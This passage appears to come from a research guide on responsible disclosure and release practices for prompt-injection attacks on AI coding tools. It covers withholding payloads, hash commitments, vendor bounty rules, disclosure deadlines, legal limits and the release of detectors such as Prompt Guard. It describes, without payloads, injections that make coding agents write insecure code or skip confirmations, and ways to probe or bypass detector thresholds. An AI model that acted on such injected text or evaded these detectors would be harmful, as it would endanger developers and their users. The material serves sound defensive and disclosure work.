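Restricted records can also hide bad results. *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual* proposes putting methods and results in a public report and payloads in a restricted one, and it acknowledges this risk. It says the public report must still disclose every consequential failure, the affected version, whether the attack completed an action, and what remains unfixed. The restricted report should also keep failed attacks, false alarms and disagreements between evaluators, since omitting them can make a defence look more reliable than it was. This is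 a good safeguard if the reviewer sees the whole record and not just the parts the authors chose to show.

#### Gated access

Under gated access, approved people receive the material and can use it in their own work. This allows much more than a review, because several teams can test the payloads on different tools and develop better defences. But it is hard to decide whom to approve. *ADVERSA* offers summaries of two withheld test objectives to "verified AI safety researchers" but gives no criteria for verification, and replication depends on whether one author is willing to answer requests.

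Anthropic initially restricted Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organizations that would use it to find flaws in software. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) names Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services and CrowdStrike among them. Such lists tend to cover many users through a few large vendors but leave out most volunteer maintainers, independent researchers and small companies. A similar list for injection payloads would miss many of the people who build coding tools.

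People who are given access to restricted material may not be allowed to share what they find. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that users of Mythos Preview initially had to sign confidentiality agreements that stopped them sharing their findings, and that Anthropic later loosened this rule. Authors who restrict access to a dataset should let recipients publish whatever they conclude from it, including that the original paper was wrong.

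Gates also leak. If each of n recipients independently has a probability q of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of 50 recipients has an independent 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak is 39%. Admitting more people makes access fairer but a leak more likely, so authors should share under restricted access only material that they could tolerate eventually becoming public.

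#### Delayed release

Delaying release avoids having to choose recipients, because everyone gets the material on the same day. Like an embargo, a delay suits payloads that exploit something a vendor can fix. Authors should state the release date, or the event that will trigger release, in the paper itself, because otherwise the delay can become permanent without anyone noticing.

Delaying release of the attack material makes it safer to publish but less useful for checking the paper. If a provider has replaced the model in the meantime, nobody can confirm that the payloads ever worked on the old one. Authors can partly avoid this by also running their tests on an open-weight model, since others can download the same version years later. But old copies of that model stay vulnerable, so a delay does little to protect people who keep using them. It also doesn't help developers who need to test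 their tools now.

#### Publishing a hash

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Changing the file changes the fingerprint, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. Authors can therefore publish the fingerprint of their private data together with the paper:

c = H(r ‖ m)

Here m is the private file, r is a long random number joined to it, and H is the hash function. The authors publish c and keep r and m secret. When they later release both, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the file hasn't changed.

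Including a secret 256-bit random number in each hash stops people from guessing the contents. The main parts of the generator that Szczepaniak and colleagues built can combine in about 800,000 ways. Without the random number, someone with the lists of parts could hash every combination on a laptop within seconds and identify a payload by matching its published hash.

Anthropic (2026) uses hashes to track software vulnerabilities that its models find. By November 2, its public ledger had 7,349 entries, each with the hash of one finding. An entry shows only the hash and a date until the software's maintainer is told about the finding. The severity appears after that, and the project's name appears once the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the entry stays on the list with a label. Otherwise, an organization could commit to many claims and delete those that turned out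 badly.

Using a separate hash for each item also allows spot checks. Suppose a paper reports 46 successful attacks and publishes a hash of each payload, and a reviewer asks to see ten of the payloads, chosen at random. If nine of the 46 attacks had not really succeeded, the reviewer would have about a 91% chance of drawing at least one of them. Only the reviewer would see the ten payloads, which are less than a quarter of the total.

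A hash proves that the authors had a particular file, but not that its contents are correct or complete. Authors can leave out embarrassing failures before they compute the hash, and the findings they include may be wrong. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, 3,225 of them without an independent check, and it warns that these may include false positives. Outside firms rejected about 6% of the findings they reviewed.

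The date also needs separate proof. Anthropic takes the commitment dates in its ledger from its own records, and says they can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Authors who want to prove when they had their data should put the hash somewhere they can't backdate, such as a public archive that records the time of each deposit. Other researchers can't examine the file until the authors release it, so the hash works best with a fixed release date or a reviewer who can see the file now.

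## Telling developers and model providers before publication

Authors who keep payloads out of a paper should usually still send them to whoever can fix the tools that the payloads exploit. The standard procedure for private reports is designed for flaws that one vendor owns and can fix with a patch. Code-context injection often has no single owner and no patch that would end it, so authors have to adapt most of the steps.

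### Deciding whether there is anything to report

Many evaluations of a defence find nothing that a vendor needs to know. If published attacks work about as well as originally reported, model providers have probably known about them for months. An attack that beats only the researchers' own unreleased defence, like those in the CodeSentinel appendix, does not yet affect anyone else.

A report is worth sending if the tests found a new attack method, showed that a known method works on a product whose maker seems unaware of it, or found a way past a protection that people rely on, such as a confirmation step or another team's sanitizer. Authors who break a rival defence while comparing it with their own should tell its developers if anyone uses it.

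Before reporting a vulnerability in a product, authors should test the attack on that product, using their own accounts and decoy data, because the product may block an attack that works on the model alone. Careless reports do some harm. GitHub's *Raising the bar* describes a sharp rise in submissions that show no real security impact, and mentions that some companies have closed their reward programs because of the volume.

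### Finding out who can act

Several parties can each fix part of the problem.

| Party | What it can change | When to contact it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's training and the filters around it | The attack works on the same model in several tools |
| Maker of the coding tool | Which text reaches the model, and what the agent may do without asking | The attack depends on how the tool gathers text or runs commands |
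| Repository host | How the site displays hidden text, and which posts it removes | The attack uses text that people can't see, or is already on the site |
| Project maintainer | The planted text and the rules for contributors | A real project contains planted text |
| Developer of another defence | The detector | The attack gets past it |

It can be hard to tell which company should receive a report. GitHub takes reports about Copilot's command-line tool and coding agent, but sends flaws in Copilot Chat for VS Code to Microsoft. In 2025 the security company Tenable reported an injection hidden in a file name. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, the project's security file directed the company to Microsoft, which opened a case on August 6. Microsoft asked for screenshots or a video that day and again on August 12, but Tenable didn't see the messages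 until it logged in to the portal on September 4. On October 3 Microsoft decided that the behaviour was not a security vulnerability. Tenable would have avoided about a month's delay by including a video in its original report and checking the portal weekly.

If several services share a flaw, each needs its own report. Anthropic asks researchers to do this in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), and promises never to restrict them from reporting similar flaws to other companies.

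### What providers accept as a report of prompt injection

Most large providers reward reports of injection only when the injection does more than produce a strange answer. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer assistant, requires an effect on someone other than the attacker. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a program for safety problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws, including hijacked agents. Google apparently pays for an unauthorized action, whatever caused it, but not for an injection alone. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are out of scope, while OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists an injected prompt that unlocks someone's door among the qualifying bugs. Anthropic rewards reports of flaws in its software, including ways around the permission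 prompt in its coding agent, Claude Code.

| Company | May qualify | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Injection that exposes another repository's data, gains permissions or skips a required confirmation | Injection that only changes Copilot's output |
| Microsoft | Injection that harms the security of other users | Injection that affects only the attacker |
| OpenAI | Outside text that hijacks a user's agent at least half the time and causes harm or a data leak | Jailbreaks |
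| Google | Injection that causes a harmful action or steals data | Injection with no such effect |
| Anthropic | Ways around Claude Code's permission prompt | Jailbreaks and other problems with a model's responses |

GitHub would not pay a reward for reporting the opening example, a planted comment that makes an assistant write an insecure function. Its reward program excludes insecure suggestions because developers are supposed to review them, but GitHub does invite reports of vulnerable patterns at a separate address.

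GitHub defends this as shared responsibility. It argues that people who clone a repository or ask an AI tool to analyse untrusted code have chosen to trust that content, so an attack that depends on that choice does not bypass any of GitHub's controls. This argument is reasonable when a developer downloads a stranger's project and runs it. It is much less convincing for the hidden comments that Nakibly and Babo found, because people can't review text that the page doesn't show.

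OpenAI's 50% success-rate threshold spares its staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes some dangerous attacks. An injection that works one time in five would miss the threshold, yet an attacker who exposed 100 developers to it could expect 20 victims.

Vendors can dismiss even reports that appear to fit their rules. PromptArmor, another security company, reported that GitHub's command-line tool could run malicious commands without the user's approval. PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI downloads and executes malware* quotes GitHub's reply that this was "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk". GitHub's current rules list skipping a required confirmation among the effects that may qualify.

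Authors shouldn't treat a refusal to pay as a reason to keep quiet or as proof that the finding is harmless. If the vendor has said it won't change anything, deciding when to publish is simpler, because waiting doesn't protect users and they need to hear about the risk from someone else.

### Sending the details

A private report should contain everything the vendor needs to reproduce the attack, including the payload. GitHub asks for a short summary, steps to reproduce with evidence, and a statement of what an attacker could achieve. It will close reports that describe a danger without demonstrating it. Injection reports also need the model version, the tool's settings, and the number of attempts and successes. The counts matter because an attack that works 20% of the time will probably fail if the vendor tries it only once.

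Authors can give the payload a harmless goal, such as creating an empty file, as long as the action crosses the same security boundary as a real attack. They should send the report through the vendor's private form or security email address. A public issue tracker is a particularly bad place for an injection payload because coding agents read issue trackers.

Volunteer maintainers may never have received a security report before. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) tells them that a report is "a head start" and not a breach, and recognises that they may not know whether to trust it. Researchers can help by saying who they are, what the maintainer should check first and when the paper will be published.

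### Agreeing a date

The first message to the vendor should propose a publication date. Otherwise the vendor has little reason to hurry, and the authors may end up negotiating a week before a conference. Authors can consult the policies of organizations that report flaws in other people's products, though these policies differ a good deal.

| Policy | Flaws it covers | Usual time before publication |
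|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | Those it finds in other people's software | 30 days if critical or high severity, 45 days otherwise, or sooner if a patch comes out |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Those it finds in other people's software | No fixed time, and usually only with the vendor's consent |
| Transluce, 2026 | Security vulnerabilities it finds in public AI systems | At most 60 days, unless both sides agree to more |

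#### Why Anthropic shortened its deadline

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced on November 16 that the company would replace its 90-day disclosure window, starting with flaws it reports from January 1, 2027. Anthropic will also turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply from a maintainer, instead of 30, and publish full technical details 30 days after a patch, instead of 45.

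The new deadlines apply to open-source software and to closed software that Anthropic has permission to test, but not to flaws that outsiders report in Anthropic's own products. Anthropic asks researchers to say nothing about those flaws until it confirms in writing that they may, and its bounty rules set no deadline for that confirmation. Anthropic therefore keeps more control over the timing of disclosures about its own products than it gives to other vendors. A researcher who publishes without confirmation could also lose the company's promise not to sue, so researchers may want to ask for a date in writing at the start.

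Anthropic gives two reasons for the shorter window. AI models can help write fixes, and a bug that one model finds is increasingly likely to turn up in another model's search. If other people find a flaw at a constant average rate of λ per day, the chance that someone else has found it after t days is:

1 − e^(−λt)

If the chance of someone else finding the flaw is 1% a day, an invented rate, the chance that someone has found it is 26% after 30 days and 60% after 90. A longer window gives the vendor more time to fix the flaw, but it also gives anyone else who finds it more time to use it while users don't know about it.

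Anthropic reports that the rate of rediscovery is rising but gives no figure. In one example, the PHP flaws described below, two companies found the same bug. The evidence that fixes are getting faster is weaker. By November 2, Anthropic knew of patches for only 629, or about 12%, of the flaws it had reported. Many of those reports were probably recent, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes, but the figure is not evidence that maintainers are ready for a 30-day deadline.

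InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that the cohttp case led Madhavapeddy to call for faster patches and releases. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that disclosure still needs a process driven by people and trust, however fast AI is. The exceptions in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* partly address this concern. A maintainer who is making progress can get another 14 days, and the company will agree on a manageable pace before sending one project many reports. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days.

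OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline for publication. It keeps reports private by default but allows publication without the vendor's consent if, for example, attackers are exploiting the flaw or the vendor doesn't respond. This suits a company with staff to manage each case, but an academic team with a conference date and no security department is better off with a fixed deadline.

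For a flaw in a hosted coding tool, 45 days' notice is a sensible starting point. Jenko and colleagues gave that much notice of their INSEC attack, and the provider of a hosted tool can often change a setting for all its customers in much less time. Authors should count the 45 days back from the day they first share the paper outside the team, which may be months before a conference publishes it.

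#### OpenAI's plan for flaws in widely used software

PHP, the language behind a large share of the world's websites, presented the opposite problem, because many organizations had to install the fix. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, published on October 21, 2026, describes a two-month effort to deal with two critical flaws in the language. The security company Calif had found one using GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, independently found both.

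*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage process that OpenAI proposed based on the experience. First, maintainers and researchers confirm the bug, build a fix, and use frontier models to look for ways around the fix. Organizations that protect many users are told next, so that a hosting company, for example, can test a temporary protection. Governments are included at the third stage. Fourth, once the fix and the date are settled, maintainers tell a wider group of distributors and operators. The last stage, after the patch is out, is guidance and help with installing it.

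Maintainers decide which organizations to tell before publication based on whether the organization protects others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep the details secret. They give each one only the information its job requires, which might be signs of an attack to look for in its logs or a working exploit.

The PHP embargo nearly held, but Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the process broke down at release, as companies scrambled to patch and many sites went offline as a precaution. The embargo lasted two months, about twice Anthropic's new 30-day window for critical flaws, even though some of the industry's best-equipped companies were helping. Thirty days will often be too short for software that thousands of organizations must update themselves.

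Most injection papers don't need to involve governments or go through five rounds of notification, but the first stage is worth copying. If a vendor offers a fix before publication, the authors should attack it with the same adaptive methods they used on the original product. A fix that blocks only the reported payload may fail within minutes of publication.

### When every model shares the weakness

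If an attack works because models confuse instructions with data, authors can't wait for a complete fix. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the most useful approach to this. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability must be reproducible, be widely agreed to be undesirable, give attackers meaningful help in causing near-term harm, and have a specific, feasible fix. Transluce generally tells developers about these first.

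Transluce decides case by case whether to give developers advance notice of behavioural flaws, which include most problems with how a model acts, such as deception or excessive agreement with the user. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or just stop people from choosing a safer product.

A single injection paper can report both a behavioural flaw in a model and a fixable flaw in a tool. It might find that misleading names influence a model, a problem with no specific fix. If the same experiment shows that one tool sends files to an outside server without asking the user, the tool's maker can fix that and should get a private report and a deadline. Authors can publish the general finding on schedule while they hold back the details of the fixable flaw.

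#### Preamble's report to OpenAI in 2022

The earliest well-documented private report of prompt injection dates from May 3, 2022, when the AI company Preamble told OpenAI that text in GPT-3's input could override the instructions the model had received. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) records that OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes and that Preamble sent more examples the next day.

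Preamble made the report public on September 22, 142 days after sending it. Earlier that month, Riley Goodside had demonstrated the attack on Twitter and Willison had named it "prompt injection". Preamble published partly to put its own discovery on record.

Reporting the problem privately was reasonable in May 2022, when nobody knew how hard it would be to solve. But the report stayed private for much too long. OpenAI had no complete fix to prepare, and developers building products on GPT-3 could have used the warning to limit what those products were allowed to do.

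#### Trojan Source

Boucher and Anderson handled a shared weakness better in *Trojan Source* (2021). They found that characters meant for mixing left-to-right and right-to-left languages could make a human reviewer see different source code from what the compiler processed. The characters worked as the Unicode text standard specified. Compilers, editors and code-hosting sites were all affected, and the makers of each could argue that someone else should fix the problem.

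The two researchers told 19 organizations and set the same 99-day embargo for all. All 19 confirmed receipt, and nine committed to releasing a patch. Rust's compiler gained a check for the characters, and GitHub began to display a warning. Russ Cox, who led work on the Go language, thought editors and review tools should deal with the problem, not compilers.

About half the recipients of the Trojan Source disclosure had promised no fix by the deadline, but the result was still fairly good. The shared date gave willing vendors time to prepare and stopped reluctant ones from delaying everybody's warning. Injection is harder to defend against, because a visible warning neutralizes most of a Trojan Source attack but doesn't protect a model that reads the planted text anyway.

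For a weakness common to all models, authors should tell the main providers and tool makers on the same day and give them all the same short, fixed period before publication. Two to four weeks is probably enough when there is no patch to write. Vendors can use that time to tighten permissions, draft advice for customers and object if they think the paper is wrong. Authors who can't identify everyone affected can ask CERT/CC to help. Transluce also reserves the right to tell other developers whose systems probably share a flaw, and Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that model developers need a way to disclose significant risks and mitigations to each other.

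### Bargury's objection to reporting every injection

The security researcher Michael Bargury argues in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* that private reporting is often the wrong response to prompt injection. He says blocking one prompt does little, because researchers will find another, often the same day. When a vendor announces that it has fixed the problem, customers relax, although an attacker who takes control of an agent can still do anything the agent can do. He thinks the real cause is the design choice of how much power to give the agent, and that customers can't judge that choice without vivid public examples of what goes wrong.

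He proposes treating injections like malware. Security teams publicly share a new virus, or at least its hash, as soon as they can so that others can recognize it, and nobody reports each one to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. He would use private disclosure only for mistakes in an agent's architecture.

Bargury is right that blocking a prompt does not fix the weakness it exploits, and the adaptive tests described earlier support him. The Preamble case also shows the harm in keeping a general weakness quiet. GitHub partly agrees with him, since it doesn't treat the ability to steer Copilot as a vulnerability by itself, but it holds users responsible, while Bargury holds vendors responsible.

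His comparison with malware works best for attacks that criminals are already using, such as those Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub. It works less well for a researcher's new payload, which attackers might not have yet. Sharing only a hash would keep the payload secret but would hardly help anyone detect it, since any rewording would change the hash.

An outsider also can't always tell whether a successful attack depends on a general weakness of the model or on a missing permission check that the vendor could quickly add. A brief private report lets the vendor find out. Vendors can also train detectors on the reported examples, as Szczepaniak and colleagues did. Such detectors give only partial protection, but Bargury's argument isn't a reason for vendors to refuse that protection.

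Authors can show customers what an agent's design puts at risk without giving them a payload. A video of the agent leaking a decoy password is vivid enough, and authors can release it as soon as the short notice period for vendors ends.

### Publishing and recording the outcome

Authors should publish on the agreed date even if a vendor has not finished its fix, unless the vendor has a specific reason for a short extension. They can leave out the details of an unfixed flaw and tell users which setting to change in the meantime. If someone leaks the attack or starts using it, the embargo no longer protects users much, and they need the warning immediately.

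An injection will often have no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. OpenAI, for example, assigns CVE numbers to technical vulnerabilities in its products but not to jailbreaks, policy bypasses or other problems with model behaviour. So the paper, or a page that accompanies it, may be the only lasting record of what happened.

That record should give the date of each report, the product and model version, the vendor's answer, including any refusal to fix the flaw, and whether the attack still worked when the authors last tried it. Because Tenable published Microsoft's answer, Copilot users know that Microsoft considers the behaviour part of the product's design and that they shouldn't wait for a patch. Authors should update the record after publication, because vendors sometimes fix a flaw only once the public knows about it.

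### Legal limits on publishing and reporting

China has the strictest rules. Its Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021, apply to people who find or publish flaws within the country. They generally may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix. Anyone who needs to publish earlier must first assess the matter with the vendor and report to the authorities. The rules also ban distributing tools made specifically to exploit flaws for harmful purposes and giving details of an undisclosed flaw to anyone abroad except the product's vendor.

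It is unclear whether Chinese law treats an injection against a language model as a flaw in a network product. If it does, a researcher in China could report a Copilot flaw to GitHub, but probably could not show the details to a foreign co-author or reviewer before publication. Teams with members in China need legal advice before they share payloads, even privately.

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to tell the authorities when they learn that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in their product. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A researcher's authorized test doesn't trigger this duty, because it applies only when a malicious actor has used the flaw. But a report with evidence of real victims could, so authors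 who find an attack in the wild should expect the vendor to pass the information on quickly.

Researchers in the United States rely on several limited promises for legal protection. In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing. Some companies offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow their rules. Anthropic offers one, but decides for itself whether a researcher acted in good faith.

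New state AI laws have not added protection for security researchers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten measures in seven states, four of them already law, and found that none makes researchers liable or gives them a safe harbor. Disclose.io expects the measures to affect researchers indirectly, by giving developers who must guard against cyberattacks another reason to refuse ambiguous security requests. It calls Connecticut's law the best model for other states because the law defines a cyberattack as access without authorization, which excludes authorized tests.

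## Releasing the defensive tool

A published defence helps developers only if they can run it. Authors can release a sanitizer in several forms, and the form affects who can use it, who can check it and whether attackers can test ways around it in private.

### Forms of release

In the table below, "weights" are the parameters of a trained model, and "offline" means on the attacker's own computer, where nobody else sees the attempts.

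| Form | Who can deploy it | Who can inspect it | Can attackers practise offline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open code and weights | Anyone who accepts the licence | Anyone | Yes, without limit |
| Open code, private thresholds or training data | Anyone willing to fill in the missing part | Anyone can read the method, but not check how the team tuned or trained it | Yes, against a close copy |
| Hosted service | Customers who may send their code to the operator | The operator, while outsiders can only send queries | No |
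| Delivery to providers only | A few makers of coding tools, on behalf of all their users | The providers and any reviewers they admit | No, unless a copy leaks |
| Staged release | A chosen group first, everyone later | The same groups | Only after the general release or a leak |

Open release helps people the other forms of release leave out, such as developers who run a coding model on their own machines because they can't send a client's code to anyone else. But it also lets an attacker make thousands of failed attempts against the tool without anyone noticing.

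Keeping the detector's threshold private hides very little, because an attacker with the code and weights can compute the score for any text and aim for a very low one. If the attacker can also see what a deployed copy blocks, each query can halve the range in which the threshold must lie, so ten queries can narrow it to 1/1,024 of the original range. Keeping the training data private hinders reviewers more than attackers, because attackers need only the finished model, while reviewers can't tell whether the test attacks were also in the training set.

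If the tool is offered only as a hosted service, attackers have to practise where the operator can see them, and the operator can limit their queries and update every customer's protection at once. The limits would have to be tight, because adaptive attacks often need few queries.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a powerful model is much less risky when users receive only a defined output, such as a suggested patch, and cannot prompt the model themselves. The argument makes sense for a model that could otherwise write exploits, but it is less convincing for a sanitizer, because an attacker can see from the cleaned file whether the planted text survived.

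Giving the sanitizer to coding tool providers can protect millions of people who would never install one themselves. But outsiders can't verify how well it works, and people who use other coding tools get no protection. A staged release only delays when attackers can practise against the sanitizer offline, so it is most useful for finding serious faults while few people depend on it.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and trained detectors

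Kerckhoffs's principle supports open release, because a sanitizer that works only while attackers lack a copy will fail once someone leaks or rebuilds it. But open release helps a detector trained on examples less than it helps a cipher.

Outsiders who have the weights of a detector with 86 million parameters can test it, but they can't work out from the weights what it will miss. Nobody can reason about all its possible inputs the way cryptographers can when they study a cipher's design. Repairing a broken detector also takes longer than changing a cipher's key, because the developers must collect new examples, retrain the detector and persuade everyone to install the new version. Until then, an attack that works on one copy works on every identical copy.

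Users can make their copies differ by fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on their own data. Meta recommends fine-tuning its detector to improve accuracy. Fine-tuning may also make some attacks developed against the public version fail, but it is a poor substitute for a secret key. Attacks tuned against one detector often partly work against another, as those tuned against DePA did against CodeSentinel.

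For most research teams, releasing open code and weights is still the best choice. A hosted service needs money and staff for years, and secrecy adds only modest protection, as the attacks on MELON showed. A provider that adopts an open sanitizer can add its own private checks.

### What happened to Meta's open detectors

Meta released Prompt Guard, a small model that detects injections and jailbreaks, in July 2024. Its documentation, *Prompt Guard 86M*, warned that attackers could use the open release to construct inputs that mislead the model. Before the end of the month, researchers at the security company Robust Intelligence found a simple bypass that worked 99.8% of the time, according to SC Media's *Meta's PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say*. They reported it to Meta and opened a public issue on GitHub the same week. OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability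 Exposed* (2024) lists the weakness as a hazard, with no reported harm.

Robust Intelligence gave Meta almost no time to respond privately, but this was probably reasonable. The detector had only just come out, so few products could have depended on it, and the warning reached developers before they built on it.

Meta took nine months to replace the tool, announcing Prompt Guard 2 in *Sharing new open source protection tools* on April 29, 2025. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes a larger training set, a new training objective and a change in how the model divides text into tokens. The last change makes bypasses of this kind harder.

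When set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts in Meta's private test set, the first version of the detector caught 21.2% of attacks and the later version caught 97.5%. The AUROC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998. A developer who saw only the first version's AUROC would have thought the detector nearly perfect, although it missed almost four in five attacks at a false alarm rate that many users would already find too high.

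Meta calls Prompt Guard 2 open source, but anyone who wants the weights must give their legal name, date of birth and organization, and accept a licence. The licence lets people modify and redistribute the model if they display "Built with Llama", requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, and disclaims any warranty. Collecting these details gives Meta some record of who has the model, but it won't stop an attacker, who can enter a false name or get a copy from someone else.

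The second version also has a narrower purpose. Meta dropped a label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, because it had proved "too broad to be useful". Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect text explicitly written to override earlier instructions. A planted comment that merely recommends an insecure way to handle visitors' data is not that kind of text, so Prompt Guard 2 is the wrong tool for stopping this attack.

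*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines Prompt Guard 2 with two other defences. One checks an agent's reasoning for signs of hijacking. The other, CodeShield, looks for weaknesses in the code that an agent writes, which makes it the part most relevant to the planted comment. Meta uses LlamaFirewall in its own products and released it as open source. Chennabasappa told Help Net Security that it works with any AI system, open or closed, to which developers can add security checks.

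Engineers at the online retailer Trendyol later tested it with 100 payloads, and half succeeded. They also found that it missed a SQL injection weakness in code a model had written. Cyber Security News reports that they told Meta on May 5, 2025, and that by June 3 Meta had closed the report as "informative", without a reward. Although Meta had already warned that attackers could get past Prompt Guard, users still needed to know which kinds of attack got through. A public list of known failures would have been a good place for Trendyol's results.

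Academic teams often release a defence with less support. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) comes with code for a method that needs no trained detector. Before an agent reads a tool's output, a language model extracts only the data the agent needs and checks its format, so a request for a date returns only a date. The best versions kept average attack success below 1%, but the tests used three fixed attacks from AgentDojo and no adaptive ones.

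The method also suits office tasks better than programming. Code has no simple expected format, and for long text Yu and colleagues check whether the content makes the model call a tool. This check could miss a comment that changes how the model writes its next function, because the comment may not trigger a tool call.

### Early access for vetted defenders

AI companies already use staged release for their strongest security models. These models can write exploits, so the companies have more reason to vet users than a sanitizer's developer does.

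In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme that included the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in usage credits for participants. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organizations. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. It also acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to such tools.

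Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of access under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and Glasswing members are moving to the highest. OpenAI has a similar programme, which began as Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says access should be broad but "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the programme's two current levels.

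| Level | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Confirming flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations with evidence of a qualified testing team | Authorized attacks on systems, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations authorized to test critical infrastructure | The highest-risk tests |
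| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Finding flaws, reviewing code, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations and individuals | Advanced research with specialized models |

The access levels differ greatly in what they allow. In OpenAI's test of advanced security requests, its general model completed 1.5% of them with the normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. The specialized model available through Red access completed 95.0%.

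#### The complaint from small projects

Critics object that these programmes favour large organizations. The R Street Institute argues that "the little guy tends to lose" when someone other than the market decides who gets a model, and that attackers find capable models anyway. OpenUK complains that the security of open-source software will increasingly depend on commercial subscriptions, memberships and identity checks. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls the two companies a new centre of power because they help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools.

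The complaint was well founded in April, when Glasswing left out most volunteer maintainers. Anthropic's separate offer of free subscriptions to maintainers favoured popular projects. Willison (2026) reports in *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers* that applicants needed a project with at least 5,000 stars on GitHub or a million monthly downloads from npm, a package library, though Anthropic invited people who maintained something "the ecosystem quietly depends on" to apply anyway.

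Access is now much wider. An individual maintainer can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The maintainer still needs a paid plan and government photo ID, and the ID requirement will deter people who contribute under a pseudonym. Individuals can't apply for the higher levels, which cover developing offensive tools. Such tools might include a program for attacking one's own sanitizer.

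OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) lists open-source maintainers among the groups eligible for $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support. Small projects can also get help through a foundation. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) describes how the foundation's staff used Glasswing access to scan 230 repositories in three days, so maintainers didn't each need to apply.

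Free access to a defensive tool doesn't give a project the people to do the work. The Next Web (2026) points out that Anthropic's $35 million in credits for open-source security helps projects that already have somebody to use them. A lone maintainer with one free evening a week may be no safer after receiving 200 new findings, because there is too little time to fix them.

Lawfare compares early access for a trusted few to a quarantine, which gains time that is of little use unless wide distribution follows. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* adds that open models and tools give defenders capabilities similar to those attackers can obtain. Both arguments apply even more strongly to a sanitizer, because it cannot write an exploit. If its developers want a trial period, a few weeks should be enough. They should announce the general release date at the start and include some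 small projects, which are likely to have different code and problems from a large company's.

### False alarms and false confidence

A detector can score well in tests and still be nearly useless, because malicious text is so rare. In a made-up example, a company scans a million code elements, such as comments and names, of which ten are malicious. The detector catches eight of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless elements, which is about 10,000 false alarms.

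| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 989,990 | 999,990 |

The chance that a flagged element is really malicious is:

8 / (8 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0008

Only about one alarm in 1,250 is real. Reviewing each one for 30 seconds would take a person 83 hours. If the sanitizer acted automatically, it would damage 10,000 harmless comments and names to neutralize eight malicious ones, and two other malicious ones would still reach the model.

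This detector classifies about 990,000 of the million elements correctly, so the company selling it could truthfully call it 99% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate.

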